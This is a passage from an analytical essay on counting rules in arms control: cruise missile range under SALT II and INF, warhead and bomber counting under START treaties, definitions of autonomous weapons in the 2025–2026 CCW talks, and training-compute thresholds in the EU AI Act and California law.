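The treaty did not cap the range of air-launched cruise missiles. It counted bombers equipped with missiles that could fly more than 600 km toward its ceilings, and allowed an average of up to 28 such missiles per bomber. A separate document, the *Protocol to the Treaty between the United States of America* (1979), prohibited both countries from deploying sea- and land-based cruise missiles with ranges over 600 km, but allowed them to test single-warhead versions to any distance.

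The United States worked hard to keep the treaty's rules separate from the Protocol's. Vance (1978), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, described trying to word the treaty's definition so that it applied only to air-launched missiles. A general definition could have become a precedent for limiting other cruise missiles after the Protocol expired. The treaty and the Protocol ended up with nearly identical definitions.

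The Protocol's fixed expiry date also mattered, because any delay in ratification would shorten the restrictions. The negotiators had planned a three-year Protocol, and in December 1978 Gromyko still wanted the three years to start when it entered into force. The signed text instead set the expiry at 31 December 1981. Even if the Protocol had taken effect on the day of signature, it would have lasted only about two and a half years.

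Critics in the United States called the Protocol one-sided because it restricted American cruise missiles but not the Backfire or the SS-20, the new Soviet missile aimed mainly at Europe. This complaint was weak in the short run because, according to American officials, the missiles would not be ready before the Protocol expired, so the country could not have broken the limits even if it had wanted to. NATO's December 1979 plan to base 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe was to start only in 1983. The better objection was that Moscow openly said it would press for an extension, and a president might find it awkward to refuse.

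The Protocol's range limits on cruise missiles were never tested, because the United States never ratified SALT II and the Protocol never took effect. Ground-launched cruise missiles began arriving in Europe in 1983.

### The 500 km floor

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whatever their warheads, but did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. For cruise missiles, the negotiators reused the SALT II definition of range almost word for word. For ballistic missiles that the treaty did not list by name, range meant the greatest distance to which the owner had tested them.

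The first dispute about the floor concerned a Soviet ballistic missile, the SS-23. Moscow put its range at 400 km, which would have left it outside the ban, while American officials put it at about 500 km. Both sides could have been honest, since a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead. In April 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up the missile, and the treaty listed it by name, so nobody had to settle its range. Negotiators had also got around a verification problem in SALT II by naming the SS-16. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23s. Soviet officers resented this for years, with some reason, because by Moscow's figures the general rule would have let them keep the missile.

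The later dispute ended the treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed a country to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, said Russia had first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test could look legal by itself, but together, he said, they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

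Russia denied it. In January 2019 the Defence Ministry displayed the missile's launch canister and said the missile's maximum range was 480 km, slightly less than the older 9M728's because its warhead was heavier. The United States and its main allies stayed away, saying that a static display could not show how far the missile flew. They were right about that, for the same reason that satellites could not measure the range of American missiles in the 1970s.

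The United States did not publish its test data, so outsiders largely had to take its word, although NATO allies endorsed the finding after receiving intelligence briefings. Stronger public evidence came in 2025, when Ukrainian officials reported that Russia was firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Russia could in theory have extended the missile's range after the treaty ended, but the report makes Russia's figure of 480 km much harder to believe.

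Russia made three main countercharges. The most serious concerned the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland, which use a version of the Mk 41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. Russia argued that the sites therefore counted as banned land-based cruise missile launchers. The United States replied that the sites lacked the software and other equipment needed to fire Tomahawks, and that it had never tested a ground-launched cruise missile from these sites.

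The American reply may have been true, but Russia could not see for itself and would have had to take it on trust. In SALT II the two governments had handled this kind of problem by requiring visible differences. In August 2019, about two weeks after the United States left the treaty, it launched a cruise missile from a Mk 41 on land, and the missile flew more than 500 km. The test showed that the launcher could fire such missiles, as Russia had feared, but not that the site in Romania had been equipped to do so.

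Russia also objected to the target missiles that the United States used to test its defences, because some flew to intermediate ranges. The United States answered that the treaty permitted such boosters for research.

The third charge was that armed American drones were cruise missiles. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned ground-launched ones that deliver weapons over the prohibited distances. A Reaper drone, which takes off from a runway and can carry missiles for well over 500 km, fits this definition quite well. The United States answered that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return and fly again. The treaty's definition does not include that distinction, though most people use the terms that way.

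## Counting warheads on missiles and bombers

A ballistic missile's warheads are as well hidden as a cruise missile's fuel, so analysts could use satellite photographs to count silos, submarines and bombers but not warheads. This mattered little while each missile carried only one. By the 1970s, however, both countries were deploying missiles that carried several and could aim each one at a different target. Arms controllers call these warheads MIRVs, short for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. (A reentry vehicle is the cone that carries a warhead back down through the atmosphere.)

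Flight tests were easier to observe than a missile's contents, because reentry vehicles separate in the open and radar can track them as they fall. So the negotiators used tests to assign a status or a number to each type of missile, instead of trying to find out what any particular missile contained.

### The multiple-warhead rule in SALT II

SALT II did not limit the total number of warheads. It allowed each side up to 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, of which no more than 820 could be land-based. A combined limit of 1,320 covered these launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

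Under the SALT II text, a missile type counted as MIRVed if its owner had tested it with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles. The Soviet SS-17 had flown both with a single warhead and with several, so every SS-17 counted as MIRVed, whatever it carried. Likewise, if one launcher had contained or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of MIRVed missiles, except those for tests and training.

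The rule overcounts by design. An SS-17 with one warhead counts toward the MIRV limit, but a country can't evade the limit by claiming that a MIRVed SS-17 carries only one warhead.

Gromyko listed the rule among Moscow's "big concessions" when he met Carter on 23 September 1977. According to the Soviet *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), Carter replied that the rule benefited both sides, because otherwise someone would have to check every missile. SALT II did not provide for the inspectors this would have required.

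### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The hardest case was a pair of missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Their 180 launchers were all of a type the Americans associated with the MIRVed SS-19, but some held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs. In the autumn of 1976 Fred Iklé told Kissinger in a secret note, *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, that there was "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators had just agreed to count all their other SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers, but they wanted to treat these two fields as a special case and said that most of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs.

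Carter wanted all 180 launchers counted within the limit of 820. When Gromyko returned a few days after their first meeting, according to the American record, he called the issue "artificially contrived" and said American satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart. Then he gave way, describing the decision as painful. The final treaty names the two fields and counts every launcher in them.

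Iklé's note suggests that the American concern was real, since he was writing privately to a colleague and had no need to pretend that the evidence was poor. American analysts may have learned more in the following year, but Gromyko offered no proof that they could tell the launchers apart.

If most of the 180 launchers held missiles without MIRVs, the overcount meant that the Soviet Union gave up more than 90 places in the limit, or at least 11 per cent of it, for weapons it did not have. Gromyko did get something in return, since he linked the concession to Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on putting MIRVs on heavy missiles.

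The rule also weakened any incentive for restraint. Once all 180 launchers counted as MIRVed, Moscow gained nothing under the treaty by leaving SS-11s in them, and could replace those missiles with SS-19s without using up more of its allowance. The treaty required future launchers without MIRVs to look different from the outside, so an owner could get a lower count by building a visible difference. But this requirement did not apply to construction already under way.

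### Missiles that could carry more than their tests showed

A rule based on tests has a gap, which Carter himself pointed out at the second meeting when he said the United States could not be sure from a test whether a new missile had MIRVs. Gromyko, who had just accepted such a rule, asked since when the United States had been "a technically underdeveloped country". Carter explained that a country could test a new missile without MIRVs and later fit it with MIRVs it had already tested on another missile.

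START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, partly closed this gap. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, of which 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. But a "warhead" in this treaty is "not a physical object, but a unit of account", as the official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, explains. The two governments agreed on a number for each existing type of missile. A new type would get the highest number of reentry vehicles in any of its tests, and for most designs the number also had to be at least

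N = 0.4 × T / w, rounded down

T is the missile's throw-weight, roughly the weight it can deliver beyond its main rocket stages, and w is the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle its owner has tested on it. If T is 1,100 kg and w is 100 kg, the missile counts as carrying at least four warheads, even if it has flown with only one.

The 40 per cent figure was negotiated. Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, which would give five warheads in this example. The Soviet Union insisted on the lower figure because some of its designs were less efficient and it did not want the rule to overcount their warheads.

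Inspectors could also open deployed missiles to confirm that they held no more reentry vehicles than their assigned number. A government could therefore prove that a missile held fewer warheads than before, but the treaty limited how far such reductions could lower that government's warhead count. In 1987 the two sides had counted each Soviet SS-N-18 submarine missile as carrying seven warheads. Moscow announced in late 1990 that it had refitted all its SS-N-18s to carry three warheads each and destroyed the platforms that held seven. The treaty used the new number, but counted the four warheads removed from each missile toward a total limit of 1,250 on such reductions.

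### Bombers that counted for less than they carried

The bomber rules worked in the opposite way from the missile rules. The treaty text (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*) sets separate American and Soviet warhead counts for bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and one count for both countries' other nuclear-armed bombers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 10 warheads each, for the first 150 | 8 warheads each, for the first 180 |
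| Additional bombers of this kind | As many as the type is equipped to carry | As many as the type is equipped to carry |
| Most such missiles allowed on one bomber | 20 | 16 |
| Bomber with other nuclear weapons only | 1 warhead | 1 warhead |

The American number was higher because American bombers carried more cruise missiles. In both cases, a fully loaded bomber counted as half the warheads the treaty let it carry. The undercount was much larger for bombers that carried only bombs or short-range missiles, since each counted as one warhead however many it carried.

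New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, replaced these numbers with a simpler rule. Every deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, even if it carried cruise missiles. For missiles, the treaty counted the reentry vehicles on board. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. A practical argument for assigning bombers a number was that neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on them in peacetime, so an inspector who counted the weapons on board would normally have found none.

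A hypothetical force has 100 bombers. Sixty can each carry 16 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and the other 40 can each carry 16 nuclear bombs.

| Counting method | 60 cruise missile bombers | 40 bombers with bombs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full actual load | 960 | 640 | 1,600 |
| START I, if the force is American | 600 | 40 | 640 |
| START I, if the force is Soviet | 480 | 40 | 520 |
| New START | 60 | 40 | 100 |

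Counted by actual load, this force would exceed New START's entire limit of 1,550 even with no missiles deployed. Under the treaty's rule, it counted as 100 warheads, which left 1,450 for missiles. The START I totals also depend heavily on what the bombers carry. If the owner replaced all the cruise missiles with the same number of bombs, the American count would fall from 640 to 100, though the bombers could still deliver 1,600 weapons.

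Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. No successor treaty was ready, so the counting rules lapsed along with the limits.

### Are slow weapons worth a discount?

The usual justification for undercounting bombers is that they are too slow to be good first-strike weapons. A rule that favours slower weapons could therefore reduce the pressure on both sides to strike first in a crisis. Carter made a version of this argument about cruise missiles in 1977, when he told Gromyko that they were too slow for a first strike.

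He was largely right about speed. The American cruise missile flew at about 530 miles an hour, by Huisken's figure, so it would take almost six and a half hours to cover 5,500 km, the distance SALT II used as the shortest between the two countries' mainlands. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour. A government could also recall bombers sent by mistake, but not ballistic missiles.

Carter also claimed that cruise missiles were easy to identify in flight. This claim was much weaker, because the American missile flew low and barely showed up on radar. A long flight gives the other side warning only if someone detects the missile or the bomber that launched it.

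The discount also favoured the United States, which had more weapons on bombers. By START I's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271. Subtracting the missile warheads leaves 2,353 for American bombers and 855 for Soviet ones. If all the bombers could really carry twice what the rules assigned to them, the totals would have been about 12,900 and 11,100, and the American lead would have been about 1,800 warheads instead of 300. (Doubling is only a rough guess. It is probably too low for the bombers that counted as one.)

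According to the official American analysis, the two sides' uncounted cruise missiles could be roughly equal, with up to 1,500 on 150 American bombers and 1,440 on 180 Soviet ones. But these are the limits the rules allowed, and the Soviet Union had fewer such bombers than its limit. At eight warheads each, the Soviet figure of 855 could represent at most 106 cruise missile bombers, with about 850 uncounted missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to add more than 70 of these bombers to use its whole allowance.

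Verification did not require the discount either. The treaty already counted each bomber beyond the first 150 at the largest number of cruise missiles that any bomber of its type was equipped to carry, and each side had to exhibit its bombers so that the other could confirm the number. The same method would have worked for the first 150, but the United States accepted it only for bombers above that threshold. The Soviets had complained that the basic rule undercounted cruise missiles, and the American analysis describes the stricter rule for additional bombers as a compromise to ease that concern.

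This makes the American motive look less pure, but if slow weapons really are less dangerous, counting a bomber's cruise missiles one for one would not have been neutral either. It would have treated them as equal to warheads that arrive in half an hour. The better criticism is that the difference in speed supports some discount, but not one of any particular size. It gives no reason to count a bomber with 20 cruise missiles as ten warheads rather than 15, or to reduce the number to one, as New START did.

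The sizes of these allowances came from bargaining, as an earlier example shows. In September 1977 Gromyko offered to accept the limit of 820 if the Americans dropped the question of heavy missiles and counted each cruise missile bomber as one MIRVed unit, according to the record of his talk with Vance. Carter then asked for a limit of 1,200 on MIRVed missiles within the total of 1,320, leaving 120 places that only such bombers could fill. Moscow wanted 1,250, which would have left 70. Carter's argument for his figure was reasonable but unrelated to the speed of bombers. He said that it balanced the Soviet advantage in heavy missiles, and that Congress and the public needed to see a balance.

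The Soviet Union also had an exemption for its Backfire bomber, which stayed outside START I's limits under a separate Soviet declaration. The Backfire therefore counted as zero, which was better for the Soviet Union than any discount. The United States again kept its forward-based aircraft out of the limits.

There is some evidence that the Americans believed their own argument that slow weapons are safer. If they did, they should have been willing to let the Soviet Union shift from missiles to bombers, and both treaties encouraged that shift. Carter told Gromyko that Moscow could use the 120 places for its own bombers too, and Huisken thought the 1977 limits virtually guaranteed that the Soviet Union would modernise its bomber force. START I then gave the Soviet Union the discount on 180 bombers, 30 more than the United States got.

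## Autonomous weapons and human control in current talks

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts incendiary bombs, blinding lasers and some other weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

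Since 2024 the talks have centred on a draft by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a report containing possible elements of an agreement, including a description of the weapons it would cover. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was a good enough basis for negotiations.

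The Review Conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

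### Four national definitions

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition is broad, but the directive exempts several kinds of weapon from its rules, including mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator guides by hand (Congressional Research Service 2020). It also exempts certain automatic defences from the special review by senior officials that it requires for other autonomous weapons.

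A British doctrine paper of 2017 set a much higher threshold, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's broader intent and work out how to achieve it. No weapon at the time could do that. A House of Lords committee complained the next year that the definition differed from those of most other governments. Russia's working papers have described an autonomous weapon as an unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement by an operator. This wording seems to exclude all munitions, however sophisticated their targeting.

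China's position paper of April 2018 gave five conditions for a weapon to count as a lethal autonomous weapon. It must be lethal, operate without human intervention or control for its entire task, and be impossible to stop once it has started. It must also kill and maim regardless of the circumstances or the target, and learn from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected.

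If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, each condition can only narrow the category. Few commanders would want an indiscriminate weapon that they could not stop, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The same month, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Under this definition, China and the United States would have given up almost nothing by accepting the ban.

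In a 2022 paper, China used the same five conditions to describe "unacceptable" systems, which it wanted states to ban. It added a category of "acceptable" systems, which could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control, could be suspended at any time, and complied with the law of war. This was an improvement because China recognised that weapons outside the five conditions also need rules. But a munition that attacks only radars, cannot be recalled, and never learns fits neither category.

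### A loitering munition and a ship's gun

Two weapons show how much these definitions differ. Israel's Harpy is a small drone with a warhead. It can circle for hours, searching for signals from enemy radars, and then dive into a radar it finds. The American Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects warships from missiles. When the crew switches it to automatic, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, because people would often react too slowly.

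The table applies each definition to a Harpy searching an area for any enemy radar and to a Phalanx in automatic mode. It includes two versions of the chair's draft and a change China proposed in August 2026.

| Definition | Harpy | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Pentagon directive | Covered | Covered, but spared the special review |
| Britain, 2017 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Russia, working papers | Probably not, because it is a munition | Probably not, because a crew supervises it |
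| China, 2018 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chair's draft, December 2025 | Covered | Covered |
| Chair's draft, 31 August 2026 | Covered | Probably covered |
| China's proposal, August 2026: "designed" to kill people | Probably not, because it is built to destroy radars | Not covered |

Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on how they are defined. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2020 that they were "not yet in widespread development". A few months later, the think tank CNAS (2021) described how the US military, after decades of automating air defence, had deployed weapons that performed every step of an engagement autonomously. Both statements can be true only if the first uses a definition that excludes most automatic defences.

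A weapon can also fall inside or outside the category depending on its use. An American statement to the talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. If an operator chooses a particular tank and fires the missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. If the operator sends the same missile to loiter over an area and find a tank by itself, it is autonomous. This distinction is sensible for a military applying its own rules, but a rival who examined the missile could not tell how its owner planned to use it. The extra fuel in cruise missiles raised the same problem in the 1970s.

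### The argument over one paragraph

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if the parameters of its target are set in advance, or if it is used only to injure people or destroy objects.

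An earlier draft of the definition said only "select and engage". Adding "identify" could exclude a weapon that chooses among targets a person has already identified. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the proposal to add the word as one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, and Norway later called accepting it a big concession.

The group spent most of 31 August 2026 on this paragraph. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the morning session, records several attempts to narrow it. The United States, India and Israel wanted it to say that the weapon engages targets "with lethal force". Russia wanted to add "causing death to a person". China wanted to specify that the weapons were designed to kill people, and Israel and India also preferred "designed to" over "can".

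These proposals look similar but would have different effects. "With lethal force" can describe what a weapon is able to do, and Australia argued that this reading would not exclude a lethal weapon used in a non-lethal way. The Russian wording seems to depend on the result. Norway objected that nobody could then say whether a weapon belonged to the category until someone had fired it. It also objected to a test based on design, because most weapons are built to produce a physical effect that can serve several purposes, and a designer's intent is hard to prove. For example, the Harpy's maker can truthfully say that it was designed to destroy radars, even though its warhead may kill the people operating them.

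Well-meant additions to a definition can also exclude the more worrying weapons. South Africa suggested covering systems that can "positively identify" a target, to add an element of reliability. Norway replied that this would exclude weapons too inaccurate to identify targets positively, which are more worrying than accurate ones.

The hardest drafting problem was an exclusion in the chair's draft, which left out any system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". Pakistan pointed out that militaries often define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this district" counted as a specific group, the exclusion would cover a munition that spent hours searching for any tank, which Pakistan considered the central case. The Red Cross, Switzerland and others wanted to write "group of specific targets"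 instead. The chair refused, because the word "group" would then add nothing.

Brazil pointed out that even if a person chooses a specific target, the situation on the ground can change while the munition circles for hours or days before striking. It wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland agreed, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates.

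That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript of the session, the chair offered a compromise. He added "with lethal force" for the countries that wanted a narrower description and "the moment of engagement" for those worried about time, but left out Brazil's "circumstances". Panama immediately asked what "lethal force" meant, since the law of war does not define the term and protects civilians from losing a limb as well as from being killed.

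On 4 September, before the group adopted the report, the chair read out his understanding of the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that whether a system was covered depended on what it could do, and that the group had considered but not adopted tests based on a system's design purpose or primary function. He said a "specific group of targets" meant something like a particular formation that the attackers themselves had identified. If they named only a class of targets and let the weapon choose among them, the weapon was still covered.

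This reading answers Pakistan's main objection and rejects China's design test. But a government that dislikes it may later argue that a chair's spoken explanation is not binding, much as Moscow refused to be bound by American interpretations of its Backfire promises. The chair's emphasis on capability also fits poorly with the exclusion, which depends on what people do in a particular attack. The American tank missile, for example, can loiter and choose its own target whether or not its operator uses that ability.

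### Would a broad definition ban the ship's gun?

Critics say military powers want narrow definitions to protect their weapons programmes. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction, and that Russia, like the United States, wants fewer limits on developing these weapons. The countries asking for a broad definition have interests too. Austria, Ireland and Mexico have far smaller arms programmes, so strict rules would probably restrict them much less.

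The objection to a broad definition is that it would also cover defensive systems that have been used for decades with little controversy. Czechia, for example, raised this concern about air and missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets. These systems have to react within seconds, and they often protect civilians as well as soldiers.

Of the weapons that meet the definition, the December 2025 draft would prohibit only those that cannot comply with the law of war or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. For the rest, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. A Phalanx would probably meet these requirements easily, since it fires at objects approaching the ship, its range is short and its crew can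 switch it off. A Harpy that searches a wide area for hours would be harder to judge, for instance if the enemy had moved a radar next to a hospital after the launch.

Norway therefore saw no problem with including the ship's gun. It also argued that states could more easily narrow a broad definition later than widen a narrow one. This is a good argument, but governments have some reason to worry about accepting a definition before they know all the rules that will apply. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) already wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

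Each state can block such additions within the CCW, which makes the worry less serious, but another forum might not give every state a veto. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions took those negotiations outside the CCW, and a definition agreed in Geneva could become the starting point for a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the issue in other forums would be counterproductive.

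A simpler way to protect defensive guns is to define autonomous weapons broadly and exempt the guns. The Pentagon's directive does roughly this for its special review, and the December 2025 draft explicitly leaves room to exclude certain types of system. The need to protect existing defences is therefore a decent argument for an exemption of the kind Czechia might want, but not for China's 2018 definition, which also left out nearly every offensive weapon anyone was likely to build.

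China has also argued that the talks should not cover technologies that "have existed for long". That would exempt the Phalanx, but it would favour countries with large stocks of older automated weapons, including the United States. A country that developed a similar gun later might have to follow rules that did not apply to the Phalanx.

Self-interest does not always obviously explain states' positions. Russia, for instance, wanted the definition to cover systems whose sensors, command equipment and weapons are in separate units. Israel wanted a narrower definition on this point, limited to a weapon's "integral" components, to exclude outside sources of information. Russia may have been thinking of rivals that rely heavily on networks of sensors, but it did not say so.

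### Human control and "major military actions"

Governments agree much more readily on the need for human control than on what it requires. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important, but that each state should decide its "forms and methods". Turkey said that human control should not mean constant direct control. Britain stressed that people, not weapons, exercise judgement and answer for the results. A government could accept all three statements and still let a munition choose its own targets for several hours.

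The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a vague phrase, but the practical limits on area, time and targets gave it some content. Anyone with the mission orders could check whether a commander had restricted a Harpy to two hours and a particular valley, while it would be much harder to check whether the commander had exercised appropriate judgement.

The United States and China have also discussed human control directly. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The affirmation also left "control" undefined, but both sides knew which weapons it covered.

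The statements that followed in September and November 2026 covered more topics, including an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described an understanding about human involvement in "major military actions". This is only one side's description and does not show that Beijing accepted the same words. American and Soviet leaders left the 1974 Vladivostok summit with different ideas about whether their agreement covered cruise missiles.

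"Involvement" is weaker than "control". A programmer who wrote a list of permitted targets a year before an attack was involved in it, and so was an officer who watched it on a screen but could not stop it. Under the chair's draft, by contrast, programming a weapon or setting its potential targets in advance would not stop it from counting as an autonomous weapon.

"Major" could refer to the number of people killed, the size of the force or the risk of escalation. A single drone strike on a patrol boat would be minor by the first two measures, but it could start a war if the boat belonged to a nuclear power. A thousand small strikes might do more damage than one large strike, even if none of them counted as major. It is also unclear whether "military actions" include cyberattacks or a Phalanx gun shooting down a missile.

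The two governments also reportedly agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which has no standard definition. Some people use it for a system that outperforms the best humans at almost everything, and others for one that does so only in important fields such as science or warfare. If a limit ever depended on the term, each government would have a reason to prefer a definition that excluded its own systems. A vague term may still help to get talks started, as with the cruiser yardstick of 1929.

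## Computing thresholds in AI and chip rules

Training computation is much easier to define than "super intelligence". It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and engineers can estimate it fairly well. Lawmakers in Europe and California use it to decide which developers face the strictest rules. The American government uses related measures to decide which chips companies may sell to China. These rules are domestic or unilateral, not treaties between rivals, but they already contain counting rules for AI, and companies have had time to look for gaps.

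The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For many language models, a good approximation of the total is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer knows both numbers before training starts, so a regulator can ask for the total in advance. The total is only a rough guide to what the model can do, just as tonnage is only a rough guide to what a warship can do.

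### What the European Union counts

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a developer gains less by keeping training compute just under it.

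The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward the total. In the table, "synthetic data" means training material that an AI model produced.

| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the developer's later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes |
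| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | No |
| Experiments that improve the model only through what researchers learn | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Excluding safety tests is sensible because counting them would give developers a reason to test less. Excluding experiments is harder to judge. A rich company could use 10^25 FLOP to find a more efficient training method, then train a model with half that amount and stay below the threshold, while a poorer company that trained the same model with the old method might exceed it.

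The guidelines accept estimates within 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 when the true total is slightly above the limit. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Articles 50 and 56 of the Act but none of the articles between them, which contain the threshold and the duties attached to it. The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the year's priorities. However, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts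 and EU governments wanted one and tens of models would soon exceed the threshold.

A fixed threshold at first binds only the few companies that can afford such a large training run, and later also binds the companies catching up with them. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt many of the followers but not the leaders. That might be right if the followers' models are no longer dangerous by current standards, but the leaders would have some reason to complain.

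### Changing somebody else's model

Many companies start with an existing model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for such models.

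The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same additional training takes more compute on a larger model. Its *General FAQ* presents the high limit as a way to spare most developers. But two companies could each add 30 per cent in turn without either exceeding the limit, and a small amount of well-chosen training might add a dangerous skill.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Read literally, this means a small firm that lightly fine-tunes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has a model above the threshold. Under the European guidelines,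 the same firm would have to add almost 7 × 10^25 operations to take on a developer's duties.

California softens this with a second measure, revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, developers making less than $500 million a year must produce a less demanding transparency report, and only large developers need a full safety framework. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law. Revenue would be a poor measure in an agreement between governments, since a state laboratory may have none.

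An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed limit for fine-tuning, which another California State Assembly analysis gives as 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30 per cent of the computing for an original model of 10^26 operations, close to the European third, but only 3 per cent for a model of 10^27. The fixed limit would therefore have become much stricter for people modifying the largest models.

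### A student and its teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can gain some of the teacher's abilities with far less computation, so it is unclear how much computation should be counted for the student.

Suppose the teacher has a trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The student has 50 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text plus one trillion written by the teacher, which takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's developer had the teacher write four trillion tokens and kept only the trillion good ones. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six in training, because the model is not learning as it writes. The teacher therefore used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to write the text.

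| What counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
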